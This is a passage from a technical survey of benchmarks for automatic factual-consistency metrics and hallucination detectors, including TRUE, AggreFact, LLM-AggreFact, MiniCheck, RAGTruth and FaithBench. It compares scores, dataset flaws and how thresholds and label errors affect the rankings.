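PAWS fits the scheme least well because it labels whether two sentences are paraphrases, not whether one is consistent with the other. In one pair, the source sentence names Tommy Lee as producer of some tracks and Michael Beinhorn as drummer, and the other sentence swaps them, which makes it inconsistent with the source. But a sentence that mentioned only Lee's part would be consistent with the source without being a paraphrase, and a metric that accepted it would be marked wrong. Honovich and colleagues include PAWS because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original.

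BEGIN's builders sorted neutral replies into hallucinated, off-topic and generic ones, and TRUE counts all of them as inconsistent. But TRUE's definition of consistency covers only factual information and leaves out opinions and chit-chat, so a generic reply that states no facts contains nothing that could be inconsistent with the source.

VitaminC supplies 60% of the texts and the summarization datasets only 5%. TRUE therefore averages over datasets instead of texts, so the 235 summaries in QAGS-CNNDM count as much as the 8,689 replies in DialFact. People wrote most of the claims in FEVER and VitaminC, and some are cruder than anything a summarization model would produce, such as the FEVER claim that Ron Weasley, the Harry Potter character, is a president.

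### What the metrics scored

The leading NLI metric is T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which Honovich and colleagues trained on the Adversarial NLI dataset. SummaC is the sentence-by-sentence NLI metric of Laban and colleagues. Q² is both a question-based metric and a dataset. The metric uses T5-11B to write the questions, answer them, and judge by NLI whether the two answers agree. All values in the table are ROC AUC multiplied by 100.

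| Metric | Average of nine datasets | SummEval | MNBM | BEGIN | DialFact | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best three | 86.0 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 86.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| NLI model (T5-11B) | 81.5 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 86.4 |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 81.7 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 88.2 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 89.7 |
| BARTScore | 72.2 | 73.5 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 65.6 | 77.5 |
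| BERTScore | 71.4 | 77.2 | 62.8 | 87.9 | 64.2 | 77.5 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 70.1 | 65.3 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 75.9 | 59.4 | 64.4 | 55.3 | 64.0 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 63.8 | 61.4 | 46.2 | 86.4 | 72.3 | 51.1 |

An average of 81.5 means that the NLI model ranks the wrong text first in almost one pair out of five. The best three metrics each reach about 75% accuracy, and averaging their scores raises this to 79%, which still misjudges about one text in five. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because the thresholds were fitted to the same texts. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels. On MNBM, the NLI model gets 66.7%, while calling every summary inconsistent would get 89.8%. The threshold formula gives both classes equal weight, which few users would choose for such unbalanced data.

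The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC. SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which contains examples adapted from FEVER, and SummaC scores 97.9 on VitaminC and 93.2 on FEVER. Including both datasets would have put SummaC first with an average of 84.0, ahead of T5-11B at 83.1.

QuestEval generates questions, as Q² does, but scores nine points lower, perhaps because it also scores how relevant a text is and because its models are smaller. CTC, which labels each word of the text as supported or not, averages 79.4. Honovich and colleagues learned of it only after the paper's acceptance and put it in the appendix, so the gap between the best three metrics and the rest looks wider in the main table than it is.

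### Where word overlap does well

Token F1, which measures word overlap, scores 86.4 on BEGIN, higher than any of the three best metrics. It averages 0.55 between a consistent reply and its source and 0.21 for an inconsistent one, by far the largest gap in TRUE. The treatment of generic and off-topic replies probably contributes to this gap, since such replies are unlikely to repeat the source's words. In PAWS, whose builders swapped words within sentences, token F1 averages 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.93 for other pairs, so it does no better than chance. ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, reaches 82.2 there.

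F1 also scores suspiciously high on FRANK, at 76.1. On the other CNN/DM summaries it scores 61.4 (SummEval) and 63.8 (QAGS-CNNDM), and on XSum summaries it scores 46.2 (MNBM) and 51.1 (QAGS-XSum). FRANK mixes the two sources, and because XSum summaries share fewer words with their articles, F1 can score higher just by separating XSum summaries from CNN/DM ones. Pagnoni and colleagues' partial correlations remove this effect, but an AUC computed over the whole dataset does not. The scores on FRANK, up to 89.4 for the NLI model, are probably too high for the same reason.

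### Why averaging three metrics helps

No metric is best on every dataset. The NLI model is significantly better than the runner-up on MNBM, FEVER and VitaminC, excluding SummaC's results on the last two, and Q² is significantly better on DialFact, PAWS and the Q² dialogues. Honovich and colleagues took this as a sign that NLI and question-based metrics complement each other, so they averaged the scores of the three best metrics for each text. This combined metric scores 86.0, which is 4.5 points higher than the best single metric.

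In the appendix's results for pairs of metrics, Q² averages 84.7 when combined with the NLI model and 84.9 with SummaC, while the two NLI-based metrics without Q² reach 83.8. Combining metrics from different families thus adds about a point over combining two from the same family, so most of the gain comes from averaging itself. An analysis of 25,761 texts that the mean classified correctly and at least one metric misclassified supports this. In 85.2% of them, two of the three metrics were right.

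### Length, model size and errors

All three leading metrics do worse once the source exceeds about 200 tokens, including SummaC, which splits its input into sentences to cope with length. T5-11B and Q² still have an AUC above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens, which surprised Honovich and colleagues. The longest source in DialFact has 174 tokens and the longest in FEVER has 286. Since the analysis excludes VitaminC, every longer source is a news article paired with a summary, so the drop may reflect the difficulty of summaries as much as the length of the sources.

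Larger models help within a given design. The NLI metric gains 4.7 points when T5-11B replaces the smaller T5-Large, and larger versions raise BLEURT (a metric trained on human quality ratings) by 3.7 points and BERTScore by 1.3. But design can matter more than size. SummaC scores within a tenth of a point of T5-11B, though its model has 59 million parameters by the count in *WeCheck* (Wu, Li et al., 2022).

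Honovich and colleagues read 80 texts that all three of the best metrics seemed to misclassify and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. Labels were also wrong in 27 of 100 texts on which one or two of these metrics had seemed to fail, but in only 10 of 100 texts drawn at random. Wrong labels are therefore more common among the texts that look hardest, and a new metric may lose points for classifying those texts correctly. The overall rate of 10% is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the rate varies between datasets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) later found wrong labels in 6.2% of a sample from PAWS and 21.2% of one from BEGIN.

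Some of the failures were real, including 21 of the 180 misclassified texts, in which the inconsistency was subtle. One source explains that "philately" is the English version of a French word that Georges Herpin coined, but the generated reply calls "philately" itself a French word. All three metrics classified the reply as consistent. In another case, French police had questioned the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, and the summary changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions Q² generated from that summary had matching answers, so the average score stayed high.

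Personal remarks make dialogue harder to check. They were the problem in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies that Honovich et al. examined. In one reply, the speaker claims never to have heard of stamps and then defines philately correctly. No source could support the personal remark, and none needs to, but an NLI model checks the whole reply and may reject it.

### Later metrics and their averages

TRUE became a standard test for new metrics. Wu and colleagues used it to test WeCheck, a metric trained on model-written texts without human labels. They collected summaries and dialogue replies from several models, added sentence pairs from PAWS, and had three existing metrics score each text. A statistical model estimated each metric's reliability from how the metrics agreed with one another, and combined their scores into a probability that the text is consistent. A language model of 435 million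 parameters, trained first on NLI data, then learned to predict these probabilities. The NLI training alone gave an average of 80.3 on the same nine datasets, and the second step raised it to 84.8. PAWS is one of the nine, but training on it had little effect on the average, since a version that learned only from summaries reached 84.6.

AlignScore goes further in pooling data, with one model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering and information retrieval. The model scores each sentence of a text against chunks of the source about 350 tokens long, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) tested AlignScore on all eleven TRUE datasets, where it averaged 86.2. The paper's variant, LIM-RA, uses a tenth of the data after cleaning,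 plus synthetic examples with altered names and numbers, and averaged 87.0.

These averages cover different datasets. PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC are easier for trained metrics, and some metrics were trained on them. Averaging the published scores over the remaining eight datasets ranks the metrics differently.

| Metric | Published average | Datasets in it | Average on the eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
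| Mean of the best three in *TRUE* | 86.0 | 9 | 85.3 |
| WeCheck | 84.8 | 9 | 84.2 |
| LIM-RA | 87.0 | 11 | 83.3 |
| AlignScore | 86.2 | 11 | 82.0 |
| NLI model (T5-11B) | 81.5 | 9 | 80.8 |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 9 | 80.6 |

None of the later metrics beats the simple mean from 2022 on the eight datasets, but they take far less compute to run. The mean uses four separate models of 11 billion parameters plus SummaC, while WeCheck scores within about a point of it using one small model.

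A metric with a high average score can also fail in odd ways. AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains typically rise to "2,000 ft", and 0.02 to the same claim without the comma.

### The released model and the datasets in use

Many later papers use "TRUE" to mean a model rather than the benchmark. The model is Google's *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture* (2022), a publicly available NLI model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. The model in the paper was trained on Adversarial NLI, which Google replaced in the released model with six other datasets, including FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC. The published average of 81.5 therefore doesn't apply to the released model, and testing that model on all of TRUE means testing it partly on datasets it was trained on.

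Researchers still use the model in 2026, often to check whether cited pages support a statement. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses it as a second judge to see whether the results depend on the first, and notes the change in training data. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a T5-11B model trained on the same six datasets, with a reference answer as the premise and a model's answer as the hypothesis, so that a consistency metric tests factuality. The paper limits its conclusions to this one model and does not extend them to NLI metrics in general.

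The datasets are also still in use, mostly for testing LLM judges. Atasoy and colleagues had two small commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the SummEval and QAGS-CNNDM summaries with a short prompt and little or no reasoning, then compared the results with TRUE's labels. On QAGS-CNNDM, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the models agreed with the labels on 86.0% and 87.7% of the summaries. The mean score of the three best metrics from 2022 agreed on 81.3%, with a threshold fitted to those same summaries. On SummEval, the models agreed on 88.7% and 86.9%, compared with 79.4% for the mean score, but accepting every summary would give 81.6%.

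## Pooled tests of metrics on text from newer models

The summaries in FRANK and TRUE come from models built in 2020 or earlier. Some of those models repeated phrases or garbled sentences, so a metric can score well on this data by detecting mistakes that current models rarely make. Later benchmarks also pool existing datasets, but they separate old text from new or drop most of the old text.

### SummaC and AggreFact

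Laban and colleagues built the SummaC benchmark in 2021 from the six largest datasets of summaries with consistency labels. All six cover news articles, and three of them (FRANK, SummEval and the dataset from Maynez and colleagues) are also in TRUE. A metric's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on the six datasets, with the threshold tuned separately for each.

The best metric, SummaC-Conv, averaged 74.4%, five points more than the question-based QuestEval, and processes articles about 19 times as fast. For each summary sentence, SummaC-Conv sorts the entailment scores of all the article's sentences into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin, instead of keeping only the highest score. Results vary widely between datasets. FactCC, for example, scored 75.9% on the dataset published with it and 59.4% on FRANK.

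Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, suspected that progress on such pooled data came mainly from detecting the errors of outdated models. Their benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine datasets and divides the summaries into three groups by the model that wrote them. The oldest group comes from models that predate the transformer, the middle group from early transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5 models fine-tuned for summarization. The table gives balanced accuracy on the CNN/DM summaries.

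| Metric | Oldest group | Early transformers | BART, PEGASUS, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| SummaC-ZS (highest score only) | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |

QAFactEval ranks first of the nine metrics tested on the oldest summaries but fifth on the newest, while QuestEval rises from last to third. A single score for the whole collection would not show these changes, because the oldest group makes up 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries.

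Newer summaries are not always harder to judge, though. On XSum, SummaC-Conv scores about the same on the oldest and newest groups (67.5% and 67.0%), and QAFactEval scores higher on the newest group (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%).

Thresholds affect the ranking too. The metrics in the table have a separate threshold for each dataset and group. When Tang and colleagues gave each metric a single threshold for the newest summaries, QuestEval came first on CNN/DM with 70.2%, and SummaC-Conv came last of the five trained metrics with 61.0%. The margins of error, three to four points either way, are too small to explain the reversal. A single threshold is also closer to practice, since a developer without labelled examples can't tune thresholds.

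Changes in the types of error are harder to identify. About half of the errors in CNN/DM summaries involve information that isn't in the article, though the share is slightly smaller for newer models. In XSum summaries, the share stays at about 70%. But two teams of annotators found different mixes of errors in XSum summaries by BART. Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries that had conflicting yes-or-no labels in different datasets. They recommended "living" benchmarks that researchers would keep updating with text from newer models, including large language models.

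### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which most of the text comes from large language models. It keeps only the newest group from AggreFact, which includes some summaries from FRANK and SummEval, so results on these benchmarks are not fully independent. It leaves out datasets with deliberately inserted errors because such errors may not resemble real ones.

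Each item pairs a document with a claim, usually a single sentence, and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported". Partly supported claims count as unsupported. In one example, a summary of an interview states that airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert interviewed accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it only for labour. To detect the error, a checker has to separate several facts within one sentence and combine statements by two speakers.

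The table shows the ten original datasets with the balanced accuracy of GPT-4 and of MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the paper's own metrics.

| Dataset | Text to check | Test claims | Unsupported | GPT-4 | MiniCheck-FT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DM | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| AggreFact, XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 76.5 | 74.3 |
| TofuEval, MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
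| TofuEval, MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| WiCE | Human-written Wikipedia claims with cited pages | 358 | 69% | 80.4 | 72.2 |
| REVEAL | Reasoning steps in answers | 1,710 | 77% | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts taken from answers | 1,566 | 76% | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59.2 | 59.0 |
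| LFQA | Long answers based on documents | 1,911 | 41% | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Average | | | | 75.3 | 74.7 |

GPT-4 and MiniCheck-FT5 have similar averages, but GPT-4 is eight points better on WiCE and MiniCheck-FT5 is seven points better on ClaimVerify. No checker in the paper scored above 60% on ExpertQA.

MiniCheck-FT5 has 770 million parameters. Checking all 13,000 test claims with it cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4. These figures exclude the cost of creating MiniCheck-FT5's training data, most of which GPT-4 wrote.

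That data was designed to teach a model to check every fact in a claim and combine evidence from several sentences. One training claim is that the Tijuana Stadium holds 3,000 people. GPT-4 wrote a document that gives the stadium's old capacity as 1,500 and reports that a renovation doubled it. Both statements are needed to support the claim, so a second document that omits the renovation serves as an unsupported example. A complementary method removes sentences from real news articles. The researchers added 14,000 such examples to 21,000 from the Adversarial NLI dataset, and without them the average fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. The method works even though only about 80% of the automatic labels were correct in a sample of 80 examples.

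LLM-AggreFact normally uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead of tuning one for each dataset, which puts some older metrics at a disadvantage. SummaC-Conv averages 62.1% with the fixed threshold and 71.3% with tuned ones, whereas MiniCheck-FT5 gains only 0.4 points from tuning. The NLI model released as TRUE averages 61.0%, or 62.9% with tuning, which is a reason to be cautious about still using it to check citations.

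### Whether to split sentences into claims

Many fact-checking systems first split each sentence into short claims and accept the sentence only if every claim passes. *MiniCheck* found this unnecessary. Splitting raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points while doubling the cost to $212, and it lowered MiniCheck-FT5's average by 1.4 points. One possible reason is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 19% of fully supported sentences that contain four claims. Splitting may still help retrieval, because each claim can serve as a separate search query.

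The finding applies to single sentences. Small metrics often judge whole summaries better when the summaries are split into claims, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found on four datasets. A small MiniCheck model based on RoBERTa averaged 62.5% when it judged whole summaries and 68.8% when it judged the claims separately. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor, did better judging whole summaries (73.5%) than separate claims (71.2%). A small model probably misses details in a long passage that a larger one can track.

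### Errors marked word by word

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes from documents found by a search. Six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 prompts, for 17,790 responses in total. The tasks were answering everyday questions, summarizing news and describing businesses from structured data.

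Annotators marked the exact words that conflict with the source or add unsupported information, and classified each error as evident or subtle. In one source passage, the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound is between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, but the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gives weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase. Added details that may well be true count as errors but have an extra tag, so users of the dataset can exclude them. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of marked spans.

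Detectors can be scored on whole responses or on the overlap between the characters they mark and those the annotators marked. For example, if the annotators mark 60 characters and a detector marks a 120-character sentence that contains them, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

| Detector | F1, whole responses | F1, marked text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 78.7 | 52.7 |

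GPT-4-turbo found 97.9% of the faulty responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were faulty. On business descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%, roughly what a rule that flags everything would achieve. The smaller model's lead doesn't prove that it would do better on other data, because it was trained on responses from the same six models, labeled in the same annotation project.

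Researchers still use RAGTruth in 2026. Its share of faulty answers ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A detector can therefore score higher by recognizing the weaker model's style, just as a metric can score higher on FRANK by recognizing XSum summaries.

### Cases on which detectors disagree

Most errors in a random sample of summaries may be too obvious to distinguish good detectors from mediocre ones. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for hard cases. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing unsuitable articles left 660 summaries of 66 articles.

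Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the field, marked spans with one of three labels. "Unwanted" errors contradict the article or add unsupported information. "Benign" additions aren't in the article but are supported by world knowledge or common sense. "Questionable" covers cases on which reasonable people might differ. Even these annotators sometimes agreed no more than chance when they worked alone. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 on a kappa-like scale for clearly consistent and clearly faulty summaries, but fell to 0.58 when the questionable cases formed a separate class.

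The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7% when benign additions were counted as consistent and questionable ones as errors. Guessing gives 50%. Scores are low partly because the examples were selected where detectors disagreed, and at least one detector must be wrong whenever two disagree. The three MiniCheck models weren't used in the selection, yet they scored only 50.5% to 55.0%. These figures are useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases, but they aren't error rates for ordinary summaries.

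Tamber and colleagues repeated the test on a version with 75 articles and left out the benign and questionable cases. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 62.5% with the same style of prompt, so ambiguous labels probably account for some of the difficulty. The table compares GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on four datasets with that of three trained metrics. Each trained metric was tested on whole summaries and on separate claims, and the table shows the results from whichever method gave it the higher average.

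| Metric | Parameters | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval, MeetingBank | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 75.7 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |

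On these pooled tests, the best trained metric scores about four points below the best LLM judge, and the smaller trained metrics score about nine and ten points below it. The prompt also matters, since GPT-4o averaged only 73.0% when asked to verify a list of claims.

Showing the judge human-annotated examples helped far more than improving its prompt. FaithJudge also gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' marks. With nine such summaries, the reasoning model o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench, up from at most 68.8% without examples. The method needs articles that people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles for each new language model but wouldn't work for a chatbot that handles unfamiliar documents.

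### Long documents

News articles are shorter than the reports and papers that people now ask language models to summarize. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) tested eleven metrics on four datasets with average source lengths of up to 7,500 words. These datasets contain errors that models made on their own, unlike stress tests that insert errors into long documents.

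A yes-or-no label leaves out more information about a 19-sentence summary than about a three-sentence one. Zhong and Litman therefore recommend scoring a summary by its share of consistent sentences, unless nearly all the summaries in a dataset are bad. The choice can change which metric looks best. On the LongEval dataset, the ranking of metrics by AUC on yes-or-no labels had almost no relation to their ranking by correlation with the share of consistent text.

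UniSumEval, another of the four, includes summaries from three kinds of model. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with the human scores.

| Metric | BART and T5 | Open language models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.02 |

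On summaries from the strongest models, every metric but Gemini has a correlation with human scores close to zero. Even a good metric would correlate somewhat less well here, because these summaries contain few errors and their human scores hardly vary. But the errors are also subtler. In a summary of a science-fiction story, GPT-3.5 called Starrett Blade a space pirate, when the character hunts space pirates, and only two of the eleven metrics detected the mistake.

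False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Only 392 of the 5,299 sentences in UniSumEval's long summaries contain an error, yet the three metrics that Zhong and Litman examined most closely each flagged more than 900. Over 75% of the flagged sentences were consistent. Balanced accuracy does not show how often alarms are false. At that error rate, a detector that correctly classifies 85% of faulty sentences and 85% of consistent ones would still raise false alarms about two times out of three.

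### The leaderboard in 2026

LLM-AggreFact has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, and its website ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B once ranked first, which LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes to carefully selected training data generated by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. By November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), newer checkers held the top five places: Jev (from Type-Safe), Clef (Cloudflare), Decider (Perplexity), d1-ultra (Liquid AI) and Nimble (Bespoke Labs).

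*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared Jev, which gives a verdict without generating text, with OpenAI's Astra on claims from all eleven datasets. Astra has the higher average over datasets, which is the statistic the leaderboard uses, but the winner depends on how the results are summarized.

| Statistic, all claims pooled | Jev | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 79.8 | 78.4 |
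| Balanced accuracy | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Macro F1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |

Jev and Astra make different kinds of mistakes. In this test, 60.0% of the claims were supported. Jev accepted 58.4% of all claims and Astra 49.7%. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply that Jev accepted about 82% of supported claims and rejected about 77% of unsupported ones, while Astra accepted about 73% and rejected about 86%. Astra would be the better choice when missed errors matter more, and Jev when false alarms do.

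Cheap checkers trail large judges by more in some other tests. *GauntletScore* mentions a comparison in which a checker scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge and cost about 1/64 as much.

Balanced accuracy of around 79% is only about four points above GPT-4's average in 2024, although the added dataset and the pooling make this comparison rough. Some of the remaining mistakes may be errors in the human labels, which ClearFacts has corrected for much of this data. The claims date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest checkers' scores don't measure how well they detect the errors of current language models.

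## Testing metrics with deliberately edited text

People have to label every text in LLM-AggreFact and the other pooled benchmarks, which contain only the errors that models happened to make. Researchers can avoid both problems by taking a correct text, changing it in a known way and checking whether the metric's score changes as it should.

A metric's score should fall when an edit adds an error and stay the same when an edit keeps the meaning. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, make both kinds of edit to a sentence about a tweet by the actor Isaiah Washington. Replacing the name with "Michelle Williams" adds an error, while shortening it to "Isaiah" keeps the meaning.

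### Injected errors and adversarial edits

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) tested ten metrics on 500 human-written summaries from each of three datasets: CNN/DM, XSum and a set of dialogues. Software added up to three errors to each summary by swapping names or pronouns, negating verbs, or replacing adjectives with their opposites. A valid metric's average score should fall as the number of errors increases. But on XSum, the average ROUGE-1 score rose from 10.76 with one wrong verb or adjective to 10.92 with three, probably because negating a verb adds common words that also occur in the article.

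Gabriel and colleagues report the correlation between the number of errors and the average score, calculated from only three averages, so values near −1 are easy to reach. BERTScore gets −1.00 for wrong names in XSum summaries, although its average falls only from 83.5 to 83.2. A random summary of another article gets 80.1. BERTScore falls as the number of errors rises, but too little to identify a faulty summary.

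Chen and colleagues read 140 summary sentences that the metric FactCC had misjudged and used them to write rules for four kinds of edit: replacing words with antonyms, changing numbers and dates, changing names, and deleting clauses or phrases. They applied each kind to six sets of sentences to make the 24 test sets of AdvFact. On one set of model-written summaries, FactCC's accuracy fell from 86% to 13% when words were replaced with antonyms, but was 87% when names were changed. FactCC had been trained on artificial errors that included swapped names but no antonyms.

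The antonym sets contain only inconsistent sentences, so a metric that rejects everything would score 100%. FEQA nearly does this on XSum summaries. It rejected 94% of the sentences with antonyms, but it also rejected 96% of the sentences from which a rule had only deleted a detail.

### One error per pair

In *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers made the edits. Each of the 889 pairs consists of a CNN/DM reference summary and a copy with one added error. In one summary, two football clubs want more "homegrown players", and the worker changed this to "foreign players". For 693 pairs, the workers had to introduce a particular type of error from a list adapted from FRANK, while for the other 196 they could choose freely.

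Pairs allow two measurements. The first, which Ma and colleagues call consistency, is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the edited summary the lower score. The second is ROC AUC, which also compares summaries of different articles. The table gives both for the 693 pairs.

| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | ROC AUC × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| DAE | 87.9 | 63.7 |
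| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 |

BARTScore ranks pairs best of the twelve metrics tested but is only fifth by AUC, while Q² is second by AUC and second to last on pairs. To see how this can happen, suppose a metric gives one article's correct and edited summaries 0.9 and 0.8, and another article's 0.3 and 0.2. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the second article's correct summary scores below the first article's edited one, so the AUC is 0.75. With more articles and the same small gaps, the AUC would approach 0.5. BARTScore measures a probability that depends on much besides one wrong word. The low pair score of Q² may come partly from ties, since its questions can miss the changed word.

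Choosing among several summaries of the same article requires a metric that ranks pairs well, while filtering summaries of many articles with one threshold requires one with a high AUC.

### Rewording long summaries

Editing a text without changing its meaning tests whether wording alone affects a metric's score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) developed such a test for short documents in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, extended it to 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights and 100 long answers based on computer-science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

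GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, substituting synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, compressing it, introducing logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. To score a summary, the researchers retrieved the source passages most similar to each sentence, kept the sentence's highest score against any passage, and averaged those scores across sentences. The table gives the mean scores for the legal summaries under four of the edits.

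| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Compressed | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

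Paraphrasing alone lowers AlignScore's average from just above 0.5 to well below it, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reject many summaries because of their wording. MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely change with paraphrase or compression. Most of the average changes are smaller for the stories and the scientific answers, although increases and decreases for individual summaries can cancel out in an average.

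The last two columns are harder to interpret because an added source sentence should score near 1, so it can raise the average even if the metric works perfectly. The legal summaries have about four sentences, so adding a fifth with a score of 1 would lift AlignScore's average from 0.52 to about 0.62, a larger rise than it showed.

The negated summaries often don't keep the original meaning. An NLI model classified between 54% and 68% of their sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues respond that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences seem to contradict the original. But in their published example, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says they don't. The large drops in MiniCheck and UniEval scores may therefore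 be correct. AlignScore's small change on the negated scientific answers, from 0.21 to 0.20, may mean that it missed the reversals rather than that it is robust.

### LLM judges on edited answers

Edited answers can test metrics for factuality as well as consistency. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes FBI, a set of 2,400 edited answers. GPT-4-turbo wrote the original answers and most of the edits, and students checked the edits by hand. The edits damage the factual content of 483 answers, for example by changing 1987 to 1887, and should not affect the grade of another 516.

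When GPT-4-turbo graded each answer without a reference and explained the grade, it failed to lower its score for 54% of the factual edits. With the original answer as a reference, it still gave full marks to 11% of the damaged answers. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of them, but it graded harshly overall, as FEQA did on the XSum summaries. It gave full marks to just 13% of the answers with harmless edits, compared with 63% for GPT-4-turbo.

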